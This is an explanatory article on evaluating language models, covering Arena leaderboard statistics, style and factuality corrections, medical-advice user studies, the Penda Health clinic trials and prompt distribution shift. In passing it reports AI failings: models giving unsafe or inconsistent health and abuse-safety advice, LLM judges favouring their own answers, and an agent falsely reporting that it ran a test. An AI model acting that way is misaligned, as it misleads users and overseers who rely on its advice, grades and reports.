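Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an LLM judge, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain in human votes. The MMLU results are also weak evidence that the gains were useless elsewhere, because a model can get better at explaining a contract or planning a trip without answering more exam questions correctly. A better test would have been to ask people outside Arena to use the three models for their own work.

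Arena's data could also help a developer prepare for particular questions. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in its January 2025 prompts.

Retiring models can distort the ranking too. The Bradley–Terry model can compare two models that never faced each other by using their results against shared opponents, but only if conditions stay the same. The Cohere researchers simulated four models while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another, and retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, so readers can see which scores may be out of date, but it does not update those scores.

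### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can also depend on very few votes even when nobody has tried to influence it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model came first. They estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, because trying every combination would have taken too long. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to check whether the top model changed. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

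In an older set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes, or about 0.003%, swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both removed votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th.

Upsets have a large effect on a Bradley–Terry score. If the fitted scores give a model a probability p of winning, a win pulls its score up in proportion to 1 − p and a loss pulls it down in proportion to p. When a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss therefore pulls its score down 19 times as strongly as a win pulls it up.

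MT-bench was much more stable. Changing its top model took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because of its expert raters and carefully designed questions. But a ranking of basketball teams from NBA results was also fragile, and 17 of 109,892 games were enough to change the leader. Basketball results don't depend on careless raters, so a fragile ranking can mean the leading competitors are closely matched.

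The method looks for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and removing two at random would rarely matter. The finding is a good reason to treat the two GPT-4 versions as tied, but it does not show that the rest of the ranking was wrong.

Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It can't safely remove every vote for a weaker model over a stronger one, because weaker models sometimes do write the better answer.

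### Adjusting scores for style

When two models are closely matched in substance, presentation can decide which one ranks higher. Arena's correction for this, called style control, dates from 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe it as a regression that adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))).

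The four z values measure how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. For length, the difference is

z₁ = (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B),

where L is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. A computer finds the model scores and the style effects together, choosing the values that best fit the votes. The adjusted ranking uses only the model scores, s, which predict how people would vote if the two answers had the same style.

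In an invented example, model A always writes 600 tokens and model B always writes 400, so z₁ is 0.2. They use the same formatting, and votes across the whole site give a length effect, γ₁, of 1. If A wins 55% of its votes against B, its lead on the log-odds scale is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Length accounts for all of that lead, so the two models have equal adjusted scores.

When Li and colleagues corrected real votes for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

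*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used a similar regression to predict which answer an LLM judge would prefer if both were the same length. The adjustment raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which makes the judge a better substitute for Arena's raters.

Style control assumes that length itself doesn't make an answer better. If longer answers win because they include a necessary step that shorter ones omit, the regression attributes the value of that step to length, and the adjusted ranking penalizes models for being thorough. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question where a written-out explanation may make an answer both longer and better. They hope to run randomized trials to measure the effect of style separately.

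The regression also assumes that a feature has the same effect on every prompt. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so it used unadjusted scores by default on its web-search leaderboard. Effects can also differ between sites. In Prolific's data, longer answers did not win more often.

Arena later tried correcting for emojis and tone as well, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, which suggests that its tone and formatting had contributed to its success. But very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably, according to Arena, because some visitors had asked the model to make fun of them.

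A competing leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. This helps isolate the quality of the text, but it also removes differences in speed that users may care about.

Correcting a leaderboard leaves the original votes unchanged, and developers may still train reward models on them. According to *From Lists to Emojis*, biased examples can introduce significant bias even when they make up less than 1% of the data.

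### Checking whether the claims are true

Style control can reduce the advantage of an answer that looks authoritative, but it doesn't check whether the answer is correct. In July 2026 Arena launched an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Arena takes a random sample of battles, extracts the claims a web search could verify, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

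Special rules apply when an answer contains no checkable claims:

| Which answers contain checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | The answer with the higher average probability of truth wins |
| Only one, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false on the whole | The answer with the false claims loses |
| Neither | No factuality result, and only the vote counts |

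A computer then fits one set of scores to both kinds of result by minimizing

(1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts,

plus a small penalty for extreme scores. Each L measures how badly the Bradley–Terry scores fit the votes or the factuality results, and w is the weight on factuality, which is 25% by default.

Suppose a model wins 60% of the votes against its only rival but 30% of the factuality comparisons. If each L is an average over its own battles, and leaving the small penalty aside, the combined result is

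0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% = 52.5%.

The model still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from about 70 points to 17. It would lose first place if the weight on factuality exceeded one third.

Arena says the default weight makes it essentially impossible for an inaccurate model to top the leaderboard. In this example, a model that wins 30% of factuality comparisons needs nearly 57% of the votes to stay ahead. That would be difficult near the top of Arena's text ranking, where even the first-place model would win only about 55% of votes against the fifteenth. A model with a large enough lead in votes could still rank first despite being less accurate.

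For the launch, Arena labelled more than 2 million claims from roughly 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. About 87% of the claims in the text battles were true, and answers averaged five claims. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. The actual share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

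Models with more votes tended to be more factual, but the relationship was weak. Most of the models that raters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's GPT models and Grok generally rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Votes are therefore a weak guide to which of these models makes fewer false claims, although a single vote could still reflect an error the rater noticed. Measuring how often the more accurate answer won would test this more directly.

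The factuality scores cover only claims that a web search can check, so they miss an agent's false report that it ran a test. Averaging also treats all claims as equally important, so nine correct background facts can largely offset one dangerously wrong dose. In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), Arena describes its fact-checking as "very pedantic" and says this may not match what is most useful to people. It gave factuality a weight of 25% to balance accuracy and preference. A hospital might reasonably want a higher weight than someone looking for party ideas.

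### Expert graders and written criteria

Some critics would rather replace the raters than adjust their votes. Surge AI, which sells data labelling and runs a competing leaderboard, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer contained the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area.

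The 52% is Surge's own figure, and the company does not explain how it selected the votes or graded the answers. If the graders always had to choose one of the two answers, random votes would have disagreed with them 50% of the time, so Arena's votes would have been slightly worse than chance. That result is hard to reconcile with the study by Chiang and colleagues, in which fact-checking graduate students agreed with the crowd 73% to 83% of the time. The models in that study were further apart in quality, which made agreement easier. Surge may also have counted ties as disagreements or chosen particularly bad votes.

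On Surge AI's leaderboard, Antidote, experts in fields such as medicine and law grade answers to prompts from their own past work. Surge AI says the experts check citations, run code and sometimes spend hours on an answer. In one case, pharmacology and neuroscience experts opened the links in an impressive-looking answer and found that they led to real research papers unrelated to its claims.

Many of these experts already know how their original problem turned out, so they can check whether an answer contains the fix that eventually worked. But because nobody has acted on the new answer, the grade is still a prediction about whether it would have helped.

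Expert grading also costs much more per comparison. In the earlier example, raters who were right 75% of the time gave the better model 55% of the votes instead of 60%. Experts who never made a mistake would give it the full 60%, and detecting that larger lead would take about a quarter as many comparisons. If each expert judgment costs more than four ordinary votes, the crowd ranks these two models more cheaply. This holds only if the crowd's mistakes don't consistently favour one model.

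Another option is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a grader applies separately to each answer. A rubric can stop good formatting from compensating for a factual error, but the grader still has to notice the error. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. In the same study, scoring several qualities separately instead of giving one overall judgment significantly improved the evaluations by LLM judges, especially on factual accuracy, but not those by crowd raters.

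LLM judges can apply a rubric cheaply to thousands of answers, but they have biases too. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. A developer who uses one model both to write answers and to grade them could overestimate its quality even with a good rubric. Comparing a sample of the grades with experts' grades would help reveal this.

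## Whether good ratings and test scores carry over to high-stakes use

Expert graders can establish that a medical answer is correct, but it helps only if the person described the problem well enough and then acts on the answer. Rating the finished answer doesn't test either step. Researchers have begun to test people and models together in health and personal safety, where a mistake at either step can do serious harm.

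### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had a medical problem at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema. The three all agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

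The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Participants worked through one or two scenarios, choosing a course of action and listing the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

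When the models were given the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). These figures imply that the control group still named one in fewer than half of its responses.

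| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions per participant response (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

Part of the loss occurred because participants gave the models too little information about the case. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

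Participants also left out some of the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. This is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random, so participants could barely tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. One participant explained their choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". People in the Rel-A.I. experiment also relied on how confident the AI seemed.

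Llama 3 was best at naming conditions on its own, but its users did no better than GPT-4o's. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions. Most of the differences between models are within the margin of error, so these results don't show that models with better answers help people less. But they also give a buyer no reason to expect the model with the best answers to help people most.

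The experiment tests whether a model's medical ability carries over to its users. Participants didn't choose between pairs of answers, so the experiment doesn't show that preferred answers helped people less. The participants also weren't ill. They each received £2.25 to work on an invented case. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or less carefully if frightened. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and newer models may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms.

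TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* describes a Mount Sinai test of a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers varied 60 cases written by clinicians to make 960 scenarios. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 48% of emergencies, although it did well on textbook ones such as stroke. No patients or other members of the public took part, so the test doesn't show whether people now communicate better with models. The results do suggest that at least one 2026 product still had trouble judging urgency.

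### Cheaper tests that missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions about a scenario correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

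The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient and consulted the same assistants. In 300 simulated conversations, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3%, so developers relying on these simulations would have expected much better results than people achieved. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly, choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 pairings of a model with a scenario.

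Simulated patients were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. On scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing an action and no higher at naming a condition. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and a weak relationship may exist. But even the upper ends of the margins of error are well below a one-for-one relationship. A simulated patient can copy every symptom from its instructions, which probably explains part of the difference. Simulated customers in the airline and retail tests were also too cooperative.

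### Ratings from the people who need the advice

Two other studies are closer to a preference evaluation because they collected ratings of answers, in this case about health and safety. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions phrased as a patient might ask them. The physicians' ratings differed clearly among the three, with ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them.

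The relationship between lay and expert ratings also depended on the model. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but they tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate. Both panels were very small. If a larger public rated answers the same way, its votes would put the models in a near tie, even though physicians can tell them apart.

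Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied chatbot advice for people whose partners use phones, trackers or shared accounts to monitor and control them. They took questions from research literature and online forums and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots built for survivors of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. Two researchers checked 268 answers against guidance from support organizations and other authoritative sources. They judged more than 80% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect.

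Many of the faults would be hard for a reader to notice. The models sometimes recommended a VPN, which hides a device's internet address, as protection against spyware already on the phone. They often didn't warn that spyware can survive a factory reset, or that an abuser who loses access may become more dangerous.

The researchers then recruited 114 survivors, who each read five answers and rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. These ratings did not differ significantly between the 22 answers that experts had judged perfect and the others. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the study could have missed a real difference, because so few answers were perfect and survivors often disagreed about the same answer.

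Survivors gave Aimee the highest average confidence, 2.35 out of 3, and found its advice the easiest to follow, but experts judged 74% of its answers unsafe, compared with 54% for GPT-4o. Survivors' ratings of Aimee, Claude and GPT-4o were statistically indistinguishable, so this is not firm evidence that people preferred the least safe chatbot. Still, an organization choosing a chatbot from these ratings would not have learned that Aimee gave unsafe answers more often than GPT-4o.

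Survivors were rating whether they could follow the advice, which depended partly on circumstances that they knew and the experts didn't. One said a separate phone plan would be difficult to get because her spouse paid the bills and would want to know why she needed it. Fear of escalation came up 72 times in the comments. Experts can establish whether a step works against spyware, but the person living with the abuser may be the only one who knows whether it is safe to try.

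### An AI check in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence that a model's ability can carry over to its users comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship provide most of the care there. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

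Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the tool sends the text to GPT-4o along with Kenyan guidelines and information about the clinic. A green mark means the model found no problem. Yellow means a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read. Red means a serious concern that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes every decision.

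Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians graded notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the reduction in errors for the first month, while clinicians got used to the tool, and for the next seven weeks, when Penda coached them in using it.

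| Type of error | First month | Following seven weeks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

In the second period, one fewer patient received a mistaken treatment plan for every 14 visits. Combined with the 13% reduction, this implies that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, so the tool helped but did not prevent most errors.

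The graders saw only the notes, so some of the improvement could be in how clinicians recorded the care. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Two physicians grading the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians did the grading and 22% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model, which would lead an LLM judge to exaggerate the benefit.

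All 36 clinicians who had access to the tool and answered a survey said it improved their care, and clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated. These figures exclude the 37% who did not answer the survey and the 87.5% of responses that nobody rated. Approval and measured quality agree here, but approval was already high before clinicians acted on the advice. About 87% of ratings were positive in the first two weeks, yet at the start of the study clinicians with the tool left red concerns unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who never saw the alerts. After Penda made the tool faster and began coaching, that share fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% among colleagues without the alerts.

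Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of their treatment. Of the patients who received some medication that graders judged inappropriate, 7.9% sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those whose medication was all judged appropriate. Korom and colleagues think patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, and the two groups may have had different illnesses. Even so, a clinic that measured its success by how many patients returned could end up rewarding unnecessary prescriptions.

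### Whether patients recovered

The first study could not show that better notes and treatment plans led to healthier patients, although they should. In follow-up calls about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

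Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomized trial in the same clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They defined treatment failure as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants called patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing each patient's group, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

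Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics; one contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI.

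The quality of the notes again improved. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and with AI Consult the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The use of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not clearly improve, though some of those groups were small. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the improvement that physicians saw in the notes.

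These results are compatible with a modest benefit to patients or with none. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Penda had also offered an earlier version of the tool since February 2024, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from it. Some benefits also take longer than two weeks to appear. A clinical officer told WEMU about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whom she would have sent home if an alert had not prompted her to check his heart. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, the baby might still have seemed well two weeks later.

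### Why the same model helped in one setting

GPT-4o powered AI Consult and was one of the models in the British experiment, so a lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain why it helped clinicians in Nairobi but not the public in the UK. The two groups gave it very different information. Clinical officers entered vital signs, examination findings and test results, while members of the public had to guess which symptoms mattered.

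They also received different help. Participants in the UK had to choose from a mixture of good and bad suggestions, while the model pointed out specific problems with decisions that Penda clinicians had already made.

Medical training doesn't guarantee that people will use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than physicians without one, and worse than the model alone. Trained users can also trust a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions on skin conditions with a model that was sometimes wrong.

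Penda's earlier version of AI Consult had the same kind of users, but clinicians had to press a button to ask for feedback. In an audit of 100 cases, Penda's quality team gave 85 of the answers one of the top two scores out of five and found none that were unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice that they could have acted on. The problem lay in how the tool fitted into a visit, which expert ratings of the answers didn't measure.

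Because the new version ran automatically, Penda had to decide when it should check the record. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda then moved the check to the moment the clinician finished each section. Early versions also gave too many red alerts, flagging gaps in the patient's history that clinicians at a busy clinic could not realistically fill. Penda relaxed the threshold so that clinicians would not start ignoring red alerts.

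Penda also put speed ahead of getting the best possible answer, choosing GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because clinicians would not use advice that arrived after they had made a decision.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Penda introduced coaching at about the time it made the tool faster, and clinicians were also gaining practice, so the larger effect in the second period could have come from any of these. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. Physicians who reviewed 1,000 red alerts from that trial considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The reviewers thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28.4% of cases, so clinicians were still leaving a good deal of sound advice unused.

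### Testing with users before release

Bean and colleagues recommend that developers systematically test medical assistants with human users before releasing them to the public. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, compares this to clinical trials for new medicines. The case for such testing is that neither exam questions nor simulated patients had predicted the two losses the researchers observed.

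Such a test should include people without the model, because even the top-ranked model can leave people worse informed than an internet search would. The British experiment could detect this only because it had a control group.

Any large developer could afford a test of this kind. Paying 1,298 people £2.25 each costs about £2,900, plus recruitment fees and the doctors' time. Data collection took less than eight weeks, but the results were published about 16 months later, after developers had released many newer models. A developer would therefore need to run the test itself or give outside researchers early access to its models. It could reuse the scenarios for later models, as long as the scenarios stayed out of the training data.

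Measuring effects on health requires a far larger trial. Under the trial's assumptions, detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 42,000 patients instead of 9,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Agweyu and colleagues decided against extending their trial. Even a larger trial in Nairobi would not show what happens elsewhere, and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that the findings may not apply in richer countries with higher standards of care.

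Requiring proof of better health before every release would therefore keep most tools out of use, including some that help. AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient. During the first Penda study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to the tool. AI Consult was running hidden in the background for comparison and had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

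A more practical approach is to test in stages, moving to the next only after good results in the current one. Bean and colleagues suggest starting with invented scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions only when people do well on those. Penda audited AI Consult's answers, tested the tool with its own staff, and then gave it to half its clinicians while monitoring reports of harm. In this last stage, responses arrived too late when many clinicians used the tool at once, a fault the earlier tests had missed. In the first month, before Penda had fixed this, an infant with low oxygen died in the group with access to the tool. AI Consult had recommended oxygen, but Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alert.

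## Whether the prompts, people and standards of tests match those of deployment

Penda tested AI Consult in the clinics where it meant to use the tool. Most evaluations are further from deployment, and their prompts, raters and standards of quality may differ from those in real use. For example, Arena found that prompts in ordinary one-model chats on its site were longer, harder and more often about coding than those in its battles.

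### How much prompts differ

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how much prompts vary and how a model performs when the prompts it was trained on differ from those it receives. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their chats. They took the opening prompts in English and divided them by date, by user group (how early people joined and how often they wrote) and by location (nine places, including California, Paris and Moscow).

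They compared sets of prompts using a measure called MAUVE, which converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the prompts into clusters and compares how two sets spread across the clusters. Scores range from near 0 for sets that hardly overlap to near 1 for sets that look alike. Sets drawn at random from the whole collection scored 0.96.

The researchers then trained small open models to imitate the answers in WildChat. For example, they trained one model on prompts sent from Tokyo and another on prompts sent from California. GPT-4o then judged which model answered new Californian prompts better. In the comparisons by date, one model's training data stopped at an earlier period, while the other's continued up to the period of the test. The table averages 192 such combinations, each tested with three base models.

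| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Comparisons lost to the matched model | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the average of the three loss rates, so it is a measure of how often the mismatched model lost, not how much worse its answers were.

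A ranking of these models would depend almost entirely on whose prompts were in the test. A model trained on prompts from Paris would typically beat one trained on prompts from Moscow on test prompts from Paris and lose to it on test prompts from Moscow. Better data from one place or user group can't explain this pattern, because each was used as a source of both training data and test prompts.

The reason for such lopsided losses is less clear. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different dates, yet the mismatched models lost about twice as often. One reason may be that the two models in each date comparison were trained on data from many of the same periods. Repetition may also have contributed, because high-volume users often reused templates and a model has an advantage on templates it was trained on.

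The published examples also suggest that a few people may supply many of the prompts from one place. Both examples from Pennsylvania ask for a script about college sports, and both from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed story". Some of the apparent effect of location may therefore come from a few individuals.

The effect of time was modest. The model with older training data won 46% of the comparisons that had a winner. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts from different dates and found that the later prompts tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions.

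These models had at most 14 billion parameters and learned from no more than 10,000 prompts each. The results are therefore better evidence about a company's specialized chatbot than about the leading models on Arena, whose developers train them on far more varied data.

### Preference training on a new subject

Seegmiller and Preum's models learned by imitation, but Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied training on preferences. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested whether such training carries over from one subject to another. In one experiment, models learned from people's choices between summaries of informal Reddit posts and then summarized news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a reference summary from the original data.

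The table shows how often the judge preferred summaries written by one model, Llama-3.1-8B. KTO trains a model on single answers labelled good or bad. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that a reward model scores above the group's average.

| Training, all on Reddit data | Wins on Reddit posts | Wins on news articles |
|---|---|---|
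| None | 45% | 16% |
| Imitation of example summaries | 60% | 36% |
| Imitation, then preferences with KTO | 81% | 51% |
| Imitation, then preferences with GRPO | 63% | 59% |

After KTO, the model did 30 points worse on news than on Reddit, but the gap was already 29 points before any training, so the improvement on each is a better measure of transfer. Compared with imitation alone, KTO added 21 points on Reddit and 15 on news, so most of the gain carried over to news. GRPO added only 3 points on Reddit but 23 on news. When models learned from answers to engineering questions and then answered cooking questions, their win rates on the two subjects mostly differed by less than nine points, in either direction.

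Performance on news rose most when the researchers replaced the human choices with artificial ones. They had a larger language model summarize each news article and labelled its summary as better than the original reference. A model trained with KTO on this data won 83% of comparisons on news, though the researchers found that such training made models' answers less varied.

The 83% may overstate the benefit. The training data ranked a language model's summary above the reference, and another language model then judged the trained model's summaries against references of the same kind. Karouzos and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano's judgments with people's only on the engineering and cooking questions, where it agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

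### Differences between groups of people

Even an evaluation with the right prompts can have the wrong raters. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) analysed conversations between 28 models and 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the US and the UK. The conversations come from HUMAINE, the project Prolific used to separate substance from flattery.

People's preferences differed more by age than by any other characteristic. A model's rank could change substantially from one age group to another, so a site with mostly young visitors could recommend a model that older people like less. Ranks can exaggerate such differences when scores are nearly equal. For the population as a whole, the analysis gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a 95.6% probability of being the top model.

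Petrova and colleagues used post-stratification, weighting each group by its share in the census, so that their results would describe the whole population. This corrects for a sample with too many people of one age. But few products have users who match the census population, so the developer of a homework helper or a service for pensioners would need weights based on its own users. Averages can also hide disagreement, because a model that younger people strongly favour and older people strongly dislike can get the same score as one that nobody feels strongly about.

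People declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when they chose an overall winner. A test of trust would need about 2.6 times as many comparisons as a test of overall preference to collect the same number of decisive votes. More comparisons may not help if most conversations give people no reason to doubt either model. Someone planning a holiday doesn't find out how the model would answer a person whose partner is tracking their phone, so the ties are weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

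### Judging someone else's conversation

HUMAINE's participants rated their own conversations. The raters who supply training data often judge answers to other people's prompts, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) compared users' ratings with outsiders' ratings. Crowd workers chatted with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B, either about an emotional experience of their own or about a topic such as the piano, then rated how much they liked the conversation. For 96 of the 314 conversations, three outsiders read the transcript and rated it as if they had been the user.

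The outsiders' average rating correlated only weakly with the user's in the emotional conversations (0.14, not statistically significant) and somewhat more in the informational ones (0.35). These estimates are rough because there were only about 50 conversations of each kind. The 95% intervals run from about −0.1 to 0.4 for the emotional conversations and from about 0.1 to 0.6 for the informational ones.

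Part of the mismatch is noise, because the outsiders also disagreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was below 0.25. Even at 0.25, the average of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.5, which would limit its correlation with the user's rating to about 0.7. The observed correlations are well below this limit, but noise could explain more of the mismatch if alpha was much lower than 0.25.

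Outsiders may also miss things that only the person in the conversation can feel. Users tended to like a conversation more when they thought the model wrote in a style similar to their own, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67, but outsiders' ratings of the same similarity did not significantly predict what users liked. Users gave both of their ratings in the same questionnaire, so a good general impression could have raised both.

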